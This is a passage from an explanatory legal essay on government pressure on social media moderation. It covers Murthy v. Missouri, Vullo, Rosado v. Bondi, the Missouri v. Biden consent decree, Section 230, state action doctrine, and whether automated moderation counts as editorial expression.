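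A post removed years later is less certain to count as a result of the original threat. The Supreme Court wrote in *Murthy* that once pressure stops, platforms remain free to enforce their policies, "even those tainted by initial governmental coercion". The justices were discussing whether the plaintiffs had standing to seek an order against future pressure, but officials would still cite the sentence in their defense.

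A dedicated channel for government takedown requests is much harder to challenge when there is no threat behind it. Dhillon Law Group's *OHandley Complaint* (2021) alleged that the defendants had created "dedicated channels" to streamline censorship requests. The Ninth Circuit instead described the portal as Twitter's own creation, which the company used because it could not review every tweet itself. The claim that an efficient channel is coercive in itself is so far only an argument.

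### Automatic obedience

A company could also program its agent to delete whatever an approved government agency reports, without checking it against any rule. The company's only decision would then be to obey, and agency officials would choose which posts came down, so it seems natural to call the government the decider.

The Fifth Circuit's decision, since reversed, and Volokh's Fourth Amendment analogies best support this view. The Fifth Circuit thought officials had gained "meaningful control" over moderation, and they would have far more control over software that carried out every request. *O'Handley* weighs against it, because the Ninth Circuit declined to infer from a 98 percent removal rate that the platforms had given up their own judgment. But the court relied on Twitter having applied its own rules, and a company that obeyed every flag could not claim to have done that.

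*Vullo* is the greater obstacle to a claim against the official. The justices based their test on a threat or an inducement, and a company that obeys automatically may have received neither. No binding authority yet supports the claim that automatic obedience alone makes a request unconstitutional. Whether automatic obedience would make the platform a state actor is a separate question.

The agent in the flood case falls in between. It applied one of the company's rules, but it may have accepted the agency's word on the only fact that mattered, whether the post was false. The Fifth Circuit objected to a similar relationship, in which platforms relied on health officials to tell them which claims about COVID-19 were false. Under *Vullo*, however, an official does not coerce anyone by supplying a fact, even a wrong one.

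### Warnings that officials need to give

A county clerk who sees a false election date, or a police officer who sees a threat against a school, needs to be able to tell the platform quickly. Vullo argued that a ruling against her would "wreak havoc at all levels of government" by making officials afraid to speak. A rule that bars officials from encouraging platforms to remove content could have that effect. Lakier cites an example from the law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat in which the FBI tells a platform that an account is a front for ISIS and persuades it to close the account. Under such a rule, the FBI would have violated the First Amendment.

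Lakier replies that a rule against coercion still allows these warnings. The clerk can report the wrong date, explain why it is wrong and ask the platform to remove the post, as long as the clerk makes no threats or promises. Officials can protect themselves further by giving reasons and being open about the limits of their powers. In *Bantam Books*, the commission gave no reasons for its choices, which left distributors to guess at the legal basis. CISA's disclaimers to Twitter were the kind of precaution Lakier has in mind. She grants that some officials may still keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

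The reply works less well for a ban on automatic obedience, because such a ban could also stop a company from acting automatically on the clerk's accurate correction. The company could avoid most of this problem by having its software check the date against the state's published election calendar, which would take about a second. A police warning about a planned attack would be harder to check, and people could die because of the delay.

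### The FTC and the FCC

The hardest current disputes involve agencies with much more power over companies than a relief agency has. In *Censorship-by-Proxy* (May 2026), Sperry argues that the Trump administration has redirected government pressure on speech through the FTC and the FCC. He wrote the paper for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that receives corporate funding. His examples include FCC chair Brendan Carr's threats to broadcasters over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and alleged "fake news". He also cites FTC investigations of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

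NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, according to Reason. The company argues that the agency made burdensome demands for information without legal justification and discouraged advertisers from using NewsGuard's ratings.

Two of the four factors, authority and consequences, weigh heavily against the government in these disputes. The FCC can take away a station's license, and an FTC investigation is costly even if it finds nothing. But older Supreme Court decisions give broadcasters weaker First Amendment protection than other media, and because regulators are supposed to investigate companies, the agencies can argue that they are enforcing the law. Under *Vullo*, that argument doesn't settle the case, because regulators may not use even real violations to suppress speech. Courts will have to look closely at the agencies' purpose.

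The FTC presents its campaign as a fight against private censorship, so some of its pressure favors keeping speech up. Lakier argues that coercing a company to carry speech should be just as unconstitutional as coercing it to remove speech, but she knew of no court that had decided the question. With automated moderation, a regulator could press a company to raise the threshold at which its classifier removes posts on a favored subject, without mentioning any particular post. Because no user would lose a post, the company might be the only party able to sue.

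## Suing officials: proof, standing and remedies

Even when an official has plainly coerced a platform, a user who lost a post must show that she has standing before a federal court will rule on her claim. Among other things, she must trace the loss of her post to the official. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost on this question despite a record of more than 26,000 pages, while those in *Rosado v. Bondi* won, relying largely on public statements by two cabinet members.

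### Why the *Murthy* plaintiffs lost

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in 2022. Three of the users were doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates. The others were Jim Hoft, who owns the news site Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates. The plaintiffs wanted an order to stop officials from pressing platforms to suppress posts. A federal judge granted one in July 2023, and the Fifth Circuit upheld a narrower version.

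The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether any official had broken the law. In *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, Howe attributes the result to the lack of any "concrete link" between the restrictions and the officials' conduct.

Two features of the case made that link hard to prove. The platforms had restricted the posts, and a court may not guess that an independent company acted because of an official. The plaintiffs were also asking for protection in the future, so past removals counted only as evidence of what might happen next. In practice they had to show that:

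1. a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular subject;
2. the platform then restricted a particular plaintiff's speech on that subject;
3. it did so because of the pressure and not for reasons of its own;
4. the official was likely to cause another restriction soon;
5. an order against the official would probably prevent it.

Some plaintiffs could not link the officials they sued to the platform that restricted their posts. Twitter and LinkedIn had restricted posts about natural immunity by one of the doctors, Martin Kulldorff. His evidence of White House involvement concerned Facebook, and nothing in the record showed that White House officials had communicated with LinkedIn. Hoft found his site on a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts, but the entry showed that the Election Integrity Partnership, not CISA, had alerted Twitter to an article. It did not show whether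 Twitter had acted on the alert.

Other claims failed because a key date was missing. Facebook had reduced the reach of a Louisiana legislator's post about children and the COVID-19 vaccine. It had also tightened its rules on that subject in November 2021, after working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The states never said when Facebook acted on the post, so the justices could not tell whether the rule change came first.

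The platforms also had their own reasons for moderating content. Facebook announced stricter rules on COVID-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Platforms told the White House several times that posts it had flagged did not break their rules.

Hines came closest. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account over an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. About a year earlier, the CDC had warned Facebook about unsubstantiated claims of vaccine side effects. The CDC's examples did not include heart inflammation, but the majority accepted that the subjects overlapped.

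Hines's other links between government contacts and Facebook's restrictions were weaker. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had replied that it already recommended no health groups, and a platform can stop recommending a group without deleting it. The majority credited Hines with "one or two potentially viable links", but Facebook had started limiting her pages in October 2020, before almost all the contacts she complained of.

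Even with better proof of past harm, the plaintiffs would still have had to show that future harm was likely. By the time Hines joined the lawsuit in August 2022, the White House was sending platforms few messages about COVID-19. CISA had stopped forwarding posts, and the government said the agency would not resume for the 2024 election. An order to stop would have changed little if officials had already stopped, because the platforms could still choose to enforce the same rules.

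The plaintiffs further argued that they had standing because they now censored themselves for fear of further restrictions, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by harming themselves over a hypothetical danger. The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other users whom the platforms had silenced. The majority called this theory "startlingly broad", since it would let almost anyone on social media sue over the removal of anyone else's content. A listener must have a specific connection to the speaker and identify a specific removal that harmed the listener.

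The existence of a government portal may be weak evidence for a lawsuit. The trial judge had written that Twitter set up a "streamlined process for censorship requests" after a flood of them from the White House. The justices checked the cited emails and found that a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told the official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

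### The dissent's answer

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, Alito (2024) dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. He argued that senior officials "continuously harried and implicitly threatened" Facebook for months, that Facebook repeatedly gave in, and that Hines was harmed as a result. The majority took its definition of standing from a 2013 opinion by Alito, as the National Constitution Center points out, but the justices disagreed about how to apply it.

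In May 2021 Facebook began demoting accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation, a change that Alito attributed to White House pressure. Facebook often fact-checked Hines's posts, so Alito reasoned that the new rule would have hidden some of them from her friends. The majority replied that Hines had never claimed this injury, and that judges should not search an enormous record for arguments the plaintiffs had not made.

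Alito also accused the majority of inventing a stricter standard. In 2019 the Court had let several states challenge a citizenship question on the census because noncitizens would predictably respond less often, although nobody could identify which households had not responded because of it. The majority answered that the census evidence was clear, while the evidence about Facebook was "murky" because Facebook had acted against Hines's posts before the White House was involved.

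The majority has the better argument about Hines, who had to prove the injuries she claimed. But Alito's method suits automated moderation well. When software enforces a rule, a change in the rule affects every account that meets its conditions. A plaintiff who can prove that an official forced the change, and that her account met the conditions, shouldn't also need an email that names her. The majority's test leaves room for this kind of proof because it requires a plaintiff to show that a third party "will likely react in predictable ways", and software with fixed settings is more predictable than a committee of policy managers.

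### The Chicago Facebook group and the video app

Kassandra Rosado sells jewelry in the Chicago area. In January 2025 she started a Facebook group, "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", where local people could post the locations of immigration agents. It had nearly 100,000 members by October, according to the *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026), which the plaintiffs swore was true. Facebook's moderators had removed five of the group's thousands of posts. Facebook had told Rosado that violations of this kind by members "don't hurt your group".

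Mark Hodges, who lives in Indiana, created the Eyes Up app through a company called Kreisau Group. The app stores videos of immigration agents at work as evidence of possible abuses. Moderators check each video before publishing it, so nobody can use the app to follow agents in real time. Apple reviewed Eyes Up in August 2025 and accepted it.

That summer, federal officials had begun to denounce a different app, ICEBlock, which lets users report where agents are. After CNN interviewed its developer, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, said she was working with the Justice Department to see whether it could prosecute the network. Attorney General Pamela Bondi said on television that the developer "better watch out". Apple removed ICEBlock on October 2 and Eyes Up the next day. In mid-October, Facebook disabled Rosado's group.

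Facebook told Rosado that the group had broken its rules "multiple times" and did not mention the government. Apple told Hodges that it had received information from law enforcement, and cited a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited" content. Apple had removed only seven apps by American developers under that guideline from 2022 through 2024. Hodges appealed, explained that the app could not track agents and offered to address any safety concerns, but Apple refused to restore it.

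### Boasts that supplied the missing link

With only Facebook's notice as evidence, Rosado would have been in much the same position as the woman whose flood post disappeared. But on October 14, Bondi announced on social media that Facebook had removed the group "following outreach" from the Justice Department. Noem credited the department the same day and promised to prosecute people who doxed agents. When a reporter asked Facebook whether the department had requested the removal, a spokesperson declined to comment and pointed to Bondi's post.

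A judge could identify the official, the platform, the subject and the order of events from these statements, whereas the *Murthy* plaintiffs had struggled to reconstruct such details from emails. The companies' own reasons also looked weak, because Facebook had found so few violations and Apple had approved the app only weeks earlier. The pressure was also continuing, since Bondi said her department would "continue engaging tech companies".

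The evidence about Eyes Up was weaker. In the remarks the plaintiffs quoted, Bondi boasted of "demanding" that Apple remove ICEBlock but did not mention Eyes Up. Apple's statements helped make up for this. The company said publicly that it had removed ICEBlock and "similar apps" because of information from law enforcement, and it gave both developers the same explanation.

Judge Jorge Alonso of the federal court in Chicago granted a preliminary injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it while the case continues, on April 17, 2026. He found that the plaintiffs would probably win because officials had demanded the removals and hinted that the companies could face prosecution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Rosado v. Bondi*. In August he refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

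The government agreed on November 12 to make the injunction permanent, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which represented the plaintiffs. The agreement came eight days before the deadline for gathering evidence, so the sworn account was never tested at trial. By then the case was called *Rosado v. Blanche* because Bondi had left office, and a lawsuit against an official in her official capacity passes to her successor. This is one advantage of an injunction over a claim against the person, who may have left office by the time the facts come out.

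### What the injunctions require

The two sides could not agree on the wording of the preliminary injunction, so the judge borrowed language from *Backpage.com v. Dart*. Alonso (2026), in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, forbade the officials and anyone acting for them to "demand or pressure" Facebook to suppress Rosado's group or keep it suppressed, or to threaten the company for restoring it. The same terms apply to Apple and Eyes Up. Because "demand or pressure" covers more than threats, an official who told Facebook to keep the group offline would violate the order even without mentioning a penalty.

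The order does not require Facebook or Apple to restore anything. Neither company was a defendant, and the permanent injunction likewise restrains only the government. To make sure the companies knew they were free to choose, the judge gave the government's lawyers seven days to email the order to Meta and Apple, including every person whom officials had contacted about the removals.

A win for Rosado therefore leaves Facebook free to restore her group without fear of the federal government, or to keep it disabled. She opened a second group the day Facebook disabled the first. It had about 50,000 members when she sued, roughly half as many as the first.

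Joshua Aaron, the developer of ICEBlock, has a separate case, *Aaron v. Bondi*, which Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for 'Coercing' the Suppression of ICE Videos* mentions. ICEBlock's makers filed it in federal court in Washington in December 2025, about two months before Rosado sued. The Chicago settlement does not resolve it because that settlement covers only Rosado's group and Eyes Up.

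Aaron's evidence of causation is in one respect the best of the three, since Bondi named his app when she took credit for its removal. Her warning to him was also a direct threat, which he can challenge whatever Apple's reasons for removing the app. His harder problem may be the content of the speech, because officials say that showing agents' current locations endangers them. That argument hardly works against an archive of old videos.

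### The *Missouri v. Biden* consent decree

The *Murthy* lawsuit, which the lower courts call *Missouri v. Biden*, continued after the Supreme Court's decision. The justices had reviewed only a preliminary injunction, so the trial judge allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence about their standing. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of censorship. Two of the five users dropped out of the case because they had joined the federal government, Jayanta Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Kulldorff in a post at the Department of Health and Human Services.

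The remaining plaintiffs and the government settled in a *Consent Decree* dated March 23, 2026. A consent decree is an agreement that a court can enforce once the judge approves it. The same day, the government's lawyers filed their opposition to an injunction in *Rosado*.

The decree is much narrower than the order the plaintiffs had won in 2023:

- It restrains three agencies: the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and CISA. The White House and the FBI, which the 2023 injunction covered, are not among them.
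- It applies to five platforms: Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.
- It protects only content that the plaintiffs post, meaning Hines, Hoft, the third doctor, Aaron Kheriaty, and the officials and agencies of Missouri and Louisiana when they act in an official capacity.
- It lasts for ten years from the court's approval.

Under the decree, the agencies may not threaten a platform with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make it suppress the plaintiffs' protected speech, whether by deleting posts or by altering its algorithms. They may still give platforms information to use as they wish, and may say that a post is wrong without attaching a threat. *Vullo* already prohibits such threats against anyone's speech, so the decree mainly gives a few people a quicker way to object.

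Under another, less familiar clause of the decree, the agencies may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a platform's moderation decisions. If a company programmed its software to delete whatever CISA flagged, CISA would arguably be directing those decisions, even if it never threatened anyone. The decree does not define the phrase, and the agency could respond that the company chose the settings. Still, the clause addresses automatic compliance more directly than the Supreme Court's test does.

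Enforcement is weak. The plaintiffs must first tell the agency what it did wrong and give it at least 15 business days to investigate and correct the problem. If it doesn't, the judge may order it to remove or retract the offending statements and declare them void. The judge cannot use the decree to award money or get a post restored. This procedure might help against a standing public threat, but when software acts on a private message within seconds, the retraction would come three weeks after the post was removed.

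The government admitted nothing, but it agreed not to dispute, for the purpose of legal fees, that the plaintiffs had prevailed. In return, the plaintiffs gave up all their federal claims arising from the facts of the case, including claims against officials personally.

### The flood post in court

The woman in Tennessee gets nothing from the decree, because she was not a plaintiff and the relief agency is not on the list. She would have to bring her own case. The table compares her position with those of Hines and Rosado.

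| What the plaintiff must show | Hines | Rosado | The flood post |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official pressed this platform about this subject | Yes, in part | Yes, Bondi said so | An agency sent a note, but the user has never seen it |
| The platform acted afterwards | Sometimes; some dates are missing | Yes | Yes, but only the platform's log can prove it |
| The platform would not have acted anyway | Doubtful | Probably | Unknown; the software might have found the post itself |
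| The pressure is likely to continue or return | Little evidence | Yes | Doubtful once the flood is over |
| An order against the official would help | Doubtful | Yes, by lifting the threat | Doubtful |

Her proof fails at the start because, even if she suspected a government request, she would not know whether it came from the relief agency, the county sheriff or the governor's office. *Murthy* requires a plaintiff to make her case against each defendant separately, so suing all three on a guess would not help.

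If she somehow obtained the platform's log, she would have better evidence about timing than any of the *Murthy* plaintiffs had. Hines had to explain gaps of months between an official's message and Facebook's action. In the flood case the gap is less than a minute, and the log would show that the agent opened the post because of the agency's form.

The platform's software might have removed the post even without the flag. Records of other posts might help settle this. Suppose the platform removed 900 of 1,000 posts that agencies flagged, and 200 of 1,000 similar posts that nobody flagged. About 200 of the flagged posts would then have come down anyway, so the flags made the difference in about 700 of the 900 removals, or 78 percent. If the software had removed 600 of the unflagged posts, the flags would account for only 300 of the 900 removals, or one in three, and the plaintiff could no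 longer say that the agency's flag had probably caused the removal of her post.

The calculation works only if the two groups of posts are alike, which is doubtful when officials choose what to flag. A court might also reject it as too general, since the *Murthy* majority complained that the lower courts had made no findings about "any discrete instance of content moderation". Rerunning the moderation decision on the plaintiff's own post without the agency's note would be more persuasive.

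Even if she proves what happened in the flood, she cannot get an injunction if the agency has no reason to report her again. Automation makes effective relief harder to get when it extends a removal to new posts. Suppose the platform trained its classifier on posts that agencies had flagged, and the classifier now removes her new posts about the shelter. An order against the agency would not retrain the classifier, and under *Murthy* the platform remains free to keep using it.

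Even if a court agreed to hear her, she would probably lose, because the agency's note contained no threat.

### Getting the records

A person who suspects that the government asked a platform to take down a post can ask the government for a copy of the request. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records without giving a reason, and the states have similar laws. The woman could ask the relief agency for every message to the platform that included her username or a link to her post. A federal agency normally has 20 working days to respond, but many take far longer.

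Public records laws are less useful when officials contact a platform through its reporting form than when they use email. The platform may hold the only copy of what an employee types into the form, and these laws do not cover platforms. An agency must search for records it holds but does not have to create new ones. It can also withhold material under exemptions for law enforcement, personal privacy and internal deliberation. The federal law does not cover the president's closest advisers either, and in *Murthy* some of the most forceful messages came from the White House.

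Records requests do sometimes work, as the Oversight Board's request to London's police showed, but the Board knew which police force to ask.

The other route is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A plaintiff can use it to get the platform's records as well as the agency's, but usually only after her complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. To survive, the complaint needs only plausible allegations, whereas the *Murthy* plaintiffs, who had already had discovery, needed evidence because they were seeking a preliminary injunction. Rosado could fill her complaint with Bondi's statements, but the woman in Tennessee could allege only that her post had disappeared.

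A judge can solve this circular problem by allowing discovery limited to standing, as the trial judge in *Missouri v. Biden* did in November 2024. The court paused that discovery three months later, and the consent decree would end the case without it.

### Money damages

A user suing for damages would not need to show that future harm is likely, because damages compensate for a past injury. The *Murthy* majority remarked that in such a case tracing that injury to the defendant "would be the whole ball game". Whether a user can bring the claim depends mainly on whether the official worked for a state or the federal government.

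Section 1983, a civil rights law from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. If a Tennessee emergency office had coerced the platform, the woman could use this law to seek damages from the responsible employee, but not from the state itself. A city or county can be liable if the violation resulted from its policy or custom, so an ongoing program of threats would expose it to more risk than a single employee's email. Damages for the loss of one post may be very small, but in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a request for a token sum, such as one dollar, can be enough to let a claim about a completed violation proceed.

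No equivalent statute covers federal officials. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents for damages over an unlawful search, although Congress had never authorized such a claim. The Court accepted two more kinds of *Bivens* claim, the last in 1980, and has refused every new kind since.

*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) nearly closed this route. An innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent threw him to the ground and, after he complained, prompted a tax audit and other investigations. The Court rejected the claim about force and held that *Bivens* does not cover First Amendment retaliation. Judges must leave a new damages remedy to Congress if there is any reason to think that Congress is better suited to create it. A claim over a coerced takedown differs somewhat from a retaliation claim, but a court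 would almost certainly reject it for the same reason. The JAWBONE Act is an attempt to supply the missing remedy.

A user silenced by a federal official can therefore bring only the kind of lawsuit in which proving a past removal is not enough. Rosado and Kreisau Group asked for an injunction, legal fees and a declaration of their rights, but not damages.

Plaintiffs who can seek damages still have to overcome qualified immunity, which protects an official from paying unless earlier decisions had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful in similar circumstances. The doctrine does not block injunctions. The NRA won unanimously in the Supreme Court, but in July 2025 the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, when she dealt with the insurers.

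An official who makes a similar threat today has a weaker qualified immunity defense, because officials now have notice from *Vullo*. The defense is stronger for an official who sends flags to a platform's moderation agent, because no court has yet held that arrangement unlawful. Even a judge who thought it unconstitutional could find that the official had no clear notice and owed the user no damages.

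## Suing the platform: state action, Section 230 and editorial rights

The woman whose flood post disappeared may never learn which agency flagged it, but she could sue the company that deleted it. She could bring a constitutional claim that the company acted on the government's behalf, or a contract or consumer claim that it treated her unfairly as a customer. Platforms usually win both kinds of case.

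### When a removal counts as state action

A user with a First Amendment claim against a platform must show that the law should attribute the removal to the government. The Ninth Circuit's *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) explains what that takes. The company must have enforced a rule that the government imposed or is responsible for, and not simply its own rule. It must also qualify as a state actor, for which judges have several tests:

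- Joint action: the company and the officials agreed on a specific course of action and carried it out together.
- Compulsion: officials coerced the company, or encouraged it so strongly that the law treats the choice as theirs.
- Nexus: the government was so closely connected to the particular action that a court can fairly hold it responsible.

Judges also ask whether the company performs a traditional government function, but the Supreme Court held in *Halleck* that hosting other people's speech isn't one.

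### A vaccine group against Meta

Children's Health Defense, a nonprofit founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., shared articles on Facebook that linked vaccines to illnesses. Starting in 2019, Meta put warnings on the group's page, labeled some posts as false and disabled its donation button, which had brought in more than $40,000 that year. The group sued in 2020. The trial judge dismissed the case before either side gathered evidence, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal by two votes to one.

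The majority found that Meta had enforced its own policy on vaccine misinformation, which was enough to defeat the claim. It also rejected the group's other arguments.

To show joint action, the group quoted the CDC's statement that it had "engaged" social media companies to "contain the spread of misinformation". The judges replied that containing misinformation could mean deleting it, making it less prominent or answering it, and nothing showed that Meta and the agency had agreed on which. In cases where plaintiffs had succeeded, the agreement was specific, as when a landlord and a police officer agreed to evict particular tenants. The judges also thought a simpler explanation for Meta's behavior was that it shared the government's view that vaccines are safe.

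The group then argued that Meta's algorithms applied a standard the CDC had supplied. It relied on a case in which a utility had barred a contractor's employee from a nuclear plant on suspicion of using or selling drugs. The employee alleged that federal regulators had pressed the utility to exclude such people, and the court let his claim proceed because that policy, if it existed, dictated the utility's decision. The term "misinformation" was too vague to dictate Meta's decisions. But if a platform gave an automated moderation agent an agency's list of false claims and told it to delete every match, the list would determine what happened to each post.

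The worker eventually lost because his evidence showed only that the utility wanted to "score Brownie points" with its regulators. The majority cited that outcome against the group's compulsion theory. Members of Congress had urged Meta to act and spoken of holding platforms "accountable", but a single legislator can't punish a company, and a company may change its behavior to avoid regulation without becoming part of the government.

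The group did not argue the nexus test, but another Facebook user did in *Rogalinski v. Meta*. His only theory of nexus was coercion, so in his case the test was the same as the compulsion test. The Ninth Circuit (2023) rejected his claim because he had not plausibly alleged any coercion.

The group compared Section 230 to federal rules on railroad drug testing. In 1989 the Supreme Court had treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches, even where the rules only permitted them, partly because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing. The group argued that Section 230 did the same for censorship. The majority answered that the law protects a company whether it leaves a post up or takes it down, so it does not favor removal.

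Judge Daniel Collins, dissenting in part, would have let the group seek an injunction on this theory because of the rest of Meta's dealings with the government. He described a Meta portal where approved CDC employees could pick a reason, such as "Vaccine Discouragement", from a menu and list up to 20 links for removal in one report.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. In a brief supporting the group, the Rutherford Institute (2025), a civil liberties organization, pointed out that *Murthy* had left open whether government pressure turned the platforms' decisions into state action. That question is still open, but lower courts keep dismissing these claims. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to order YouTube to restore videos of Kennedy's political speech that the platform had removed during his presidential campaign (Calvert, 2024, *The Supreme Court's Recent Rulings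 Buttress Platforms' Wins over Robert F. Kennedy*). In *Fletcher v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the same court ended a suit by a man who represented himself and whose Facebook account Meta had terminated. He had not identified any government coercion of Meta or any facts suggesting that the two had worked together. The woman in Tennessee, who had only the platform's notice, could not do so either.

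### When no employee reads the flag

The majority in *Children's Health Defense* wrote that Meta could use its portal to invite reports from the government, as long as its employees decided what to do "based on their own reading of the flagged posts". The judges took this condition from *O'Handley*. The flood post did not meet it, because no employee read the post.

As in a suit against the official, a court would probably treat that as a detail, because the agent applied the company's own rule.

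That reasoning would not cover a company whose agent automatically obeyed every flag. The official's choice would be the rule, which should satisfy the first requirement that Children's Health Defense failed to meet. The arrangement is also far more specific than the CDC's talk of containing misinformation, because both sides know that a flag leads to deletion. A judge might still want proof that the agency agreed to the arrangement and didn't merely benefit from it. No court has ruled on such a case, but of the arrangements discussed so far, this one gives a user the best argument that the platform became a state actor.

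A user who proves that a platform acted jointly with the government may still have limited remedies. If the platform worked with a federal agency, she can seek only an injunction or a declaration, because the Supreme Court does not allow *Bivens* suits for damages against private corporations. If it worked with a state office, she can sue the company under Section 1983. Compulsion is a harder theory to use against a platform, because a company that gave in to threats is itself a victim. The majority in *Children's Health Defense* doubted that such a company is the right defendant and cited an earlier decision that would hold only the government liable.

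### Contract and consumer claims

A user who sues as a customer rather than under the Constitution doesn't need to prove state action, but she faces a Section 230 defense. Courts apply the "publisher or speaker" clause, subsection (c)(1), to removed posts as well as to posts left up. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" objectionable material.

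Twitter permanently banned Meghan Murphy, a Canadian feminist writer, over tweets about transgender women. She sued, claiming that the company had changed its rules on hateful conduct without the notice it had promised and had then applied the new rules to old tweets. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court held that Section 230(c)(1) barred her claims for breach of contract, broken promises and unfair competition because they all challenged Twitter's decision to remove her content. The court added that the claims would have failed anyway because Twitter's terms let it suspend an account "for any or no reason".

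Section 230 may still protect a platform that blocks content at a government's request. In 2015 a federal judge in San Jose dismissed a discrimination claim by Sikhs for Justice, a group that campaigns for an independent Sikh state. The group alleged that Facebook had blocked its page in India, either on its own initiative or because the Indian government asked. The judge relied on Section 230(c)(1), and the Ninth Circuit later affirmed.

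A user could argue that a company which deletes a post under threat does not act "voluntarily", the word used in Section 230(c)(2). This is a reasonable reading, but the word does not appear in (c)(1), so the company would rely on that part instead. Meta's lawyers took a broad view of the law in the *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms Inc. Brief in Opposition* (2025), telling the Supreme Court that Section 230 "bars claims based on decisions to remove or not remove third-party content".

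Specific promises are the main exception. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee assured her that the company would take them down. The Ninth Circuit let her sue over that assurance because Yahoo's duty to her came from its promise, not from its role as a publisher. By the same logic, a platform that promised to tell users about government requests might be liable for concealing one. The user would still have to prove damages, and winning would not restore her removed post.

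### Moderation as editing

Platforms have a constitutional defense too. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why Texas probably could not control what appears in Facebook's main feed. A platform that uses its own standards to choose and order posts makes "expressive choices", much as a newspaper editor or a parade organizer does.

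If Tennessee passed a law ordering platforms to restore posts like the one about the shelter, a company could therefore object that the state was forcing it to publish something. *Moody* is a weaker defense against a claim that the company broke a promise. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper that had promised a source anonymity could be sued for naming him, because the law on promises applies to everyone.

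### Whether software can be an editor

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about automation. She would protect a platform's deletions if the people who run it decided to exclude posts that take a certain position on public health and built an algorithm to find and delete them. Even if the algorithm makes most of the deletions without a person involved, it only carries out a human choice. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool", ask it to remove "hateful" content and rely on a language model to classify posts as hateful. In that case, perhaps no human being has made an expressive choice about the posts. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, separately raised a similar doubt, so four justices have treated the question as open.

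Most real systems fall between Barrett's two examples. A company typically gives the model a written policy, tests it and decides what score leads to removal. Chance and Chang's study of reclaimed slurs suggests that these steps may not make every result the company's own decision, because the models often flagged language that the written policy would have allowed. But a newspaper keeps its rights even when an editor misapplies its style guide.

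In *Machine Manipulation*, an article in the University of Colorado's law review, Peters argues that AI editing deserves less protection than human editing for two reasons. The first is that platforms use AI to manipulate what people do and want in ways no human editor could match. The second is that a company gives up the autonomy the First Amendment is supposed to protect when it delegates decisions to a system whose programmers did not determine its choices in advance.

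The manipulation argument is about recommendations, Peters's main subject, and has little force against the deletion of a single post. The delegation argument applies directly to removals, but Peters's description of Facebook weakens it somewhat. The company adds manual rules to its models, for example to filter out posts likely to offend, which suggests that it has kept a good deal of control.

Barthold (2026) argues the opposite in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom mainly about chatbots. He says an AI company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets the model's objectives and shapes its guardrails. He rejects Barrett's search for a human choice behind each output as legally wrong and unworkable. His other main argument, that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, is strong for chatbots but doesn't help a platform that withholds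 a post from its readers.

Barthold's argument also suits some platforms better than others. A company that trains its own moderation model can claim all the choices he lists. One that rents a model chooses the supplier, the instructions and perhaps the threshold, but the supplier's engineers made most of the other choices. The platform's own choices still matter, because suppliers score the same sentence very differently, as Fasching and Lelkes found. It is harder to say whether a company that never looked into those differences has expressed anything by its choice.

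### The California ruling on feeds

In early August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila in San Jose came close to this question when he refused a request by Google, Meta and TikTok to block a California law. The law generally bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their viewing history unless a parent consents, as Calvert (2026) explains in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* quotes Davila's reasoning at length.

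Davila wrote that a platform's decision to remove posts under its community rules has a "moral valence", because the company is judging some content to be bad. He argued that a personalized feed involves no such judgment. The platform shows cat videos to people who watch cat videos, regardless of its executives' opinion of them, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

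EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California, welcomed the ruling as a setback for overbroad free speech claims. Techdirt objects that platforms also moderate through recommendations. Meta and YouTube both have written policies for content that they leave up but recommend less, and their engineers build those judgments into the ranking system. This is a good objection because it shows that Davila's line divides a single piece of software, but it doesn't show that a feed based purely on viewing history expresses anything.

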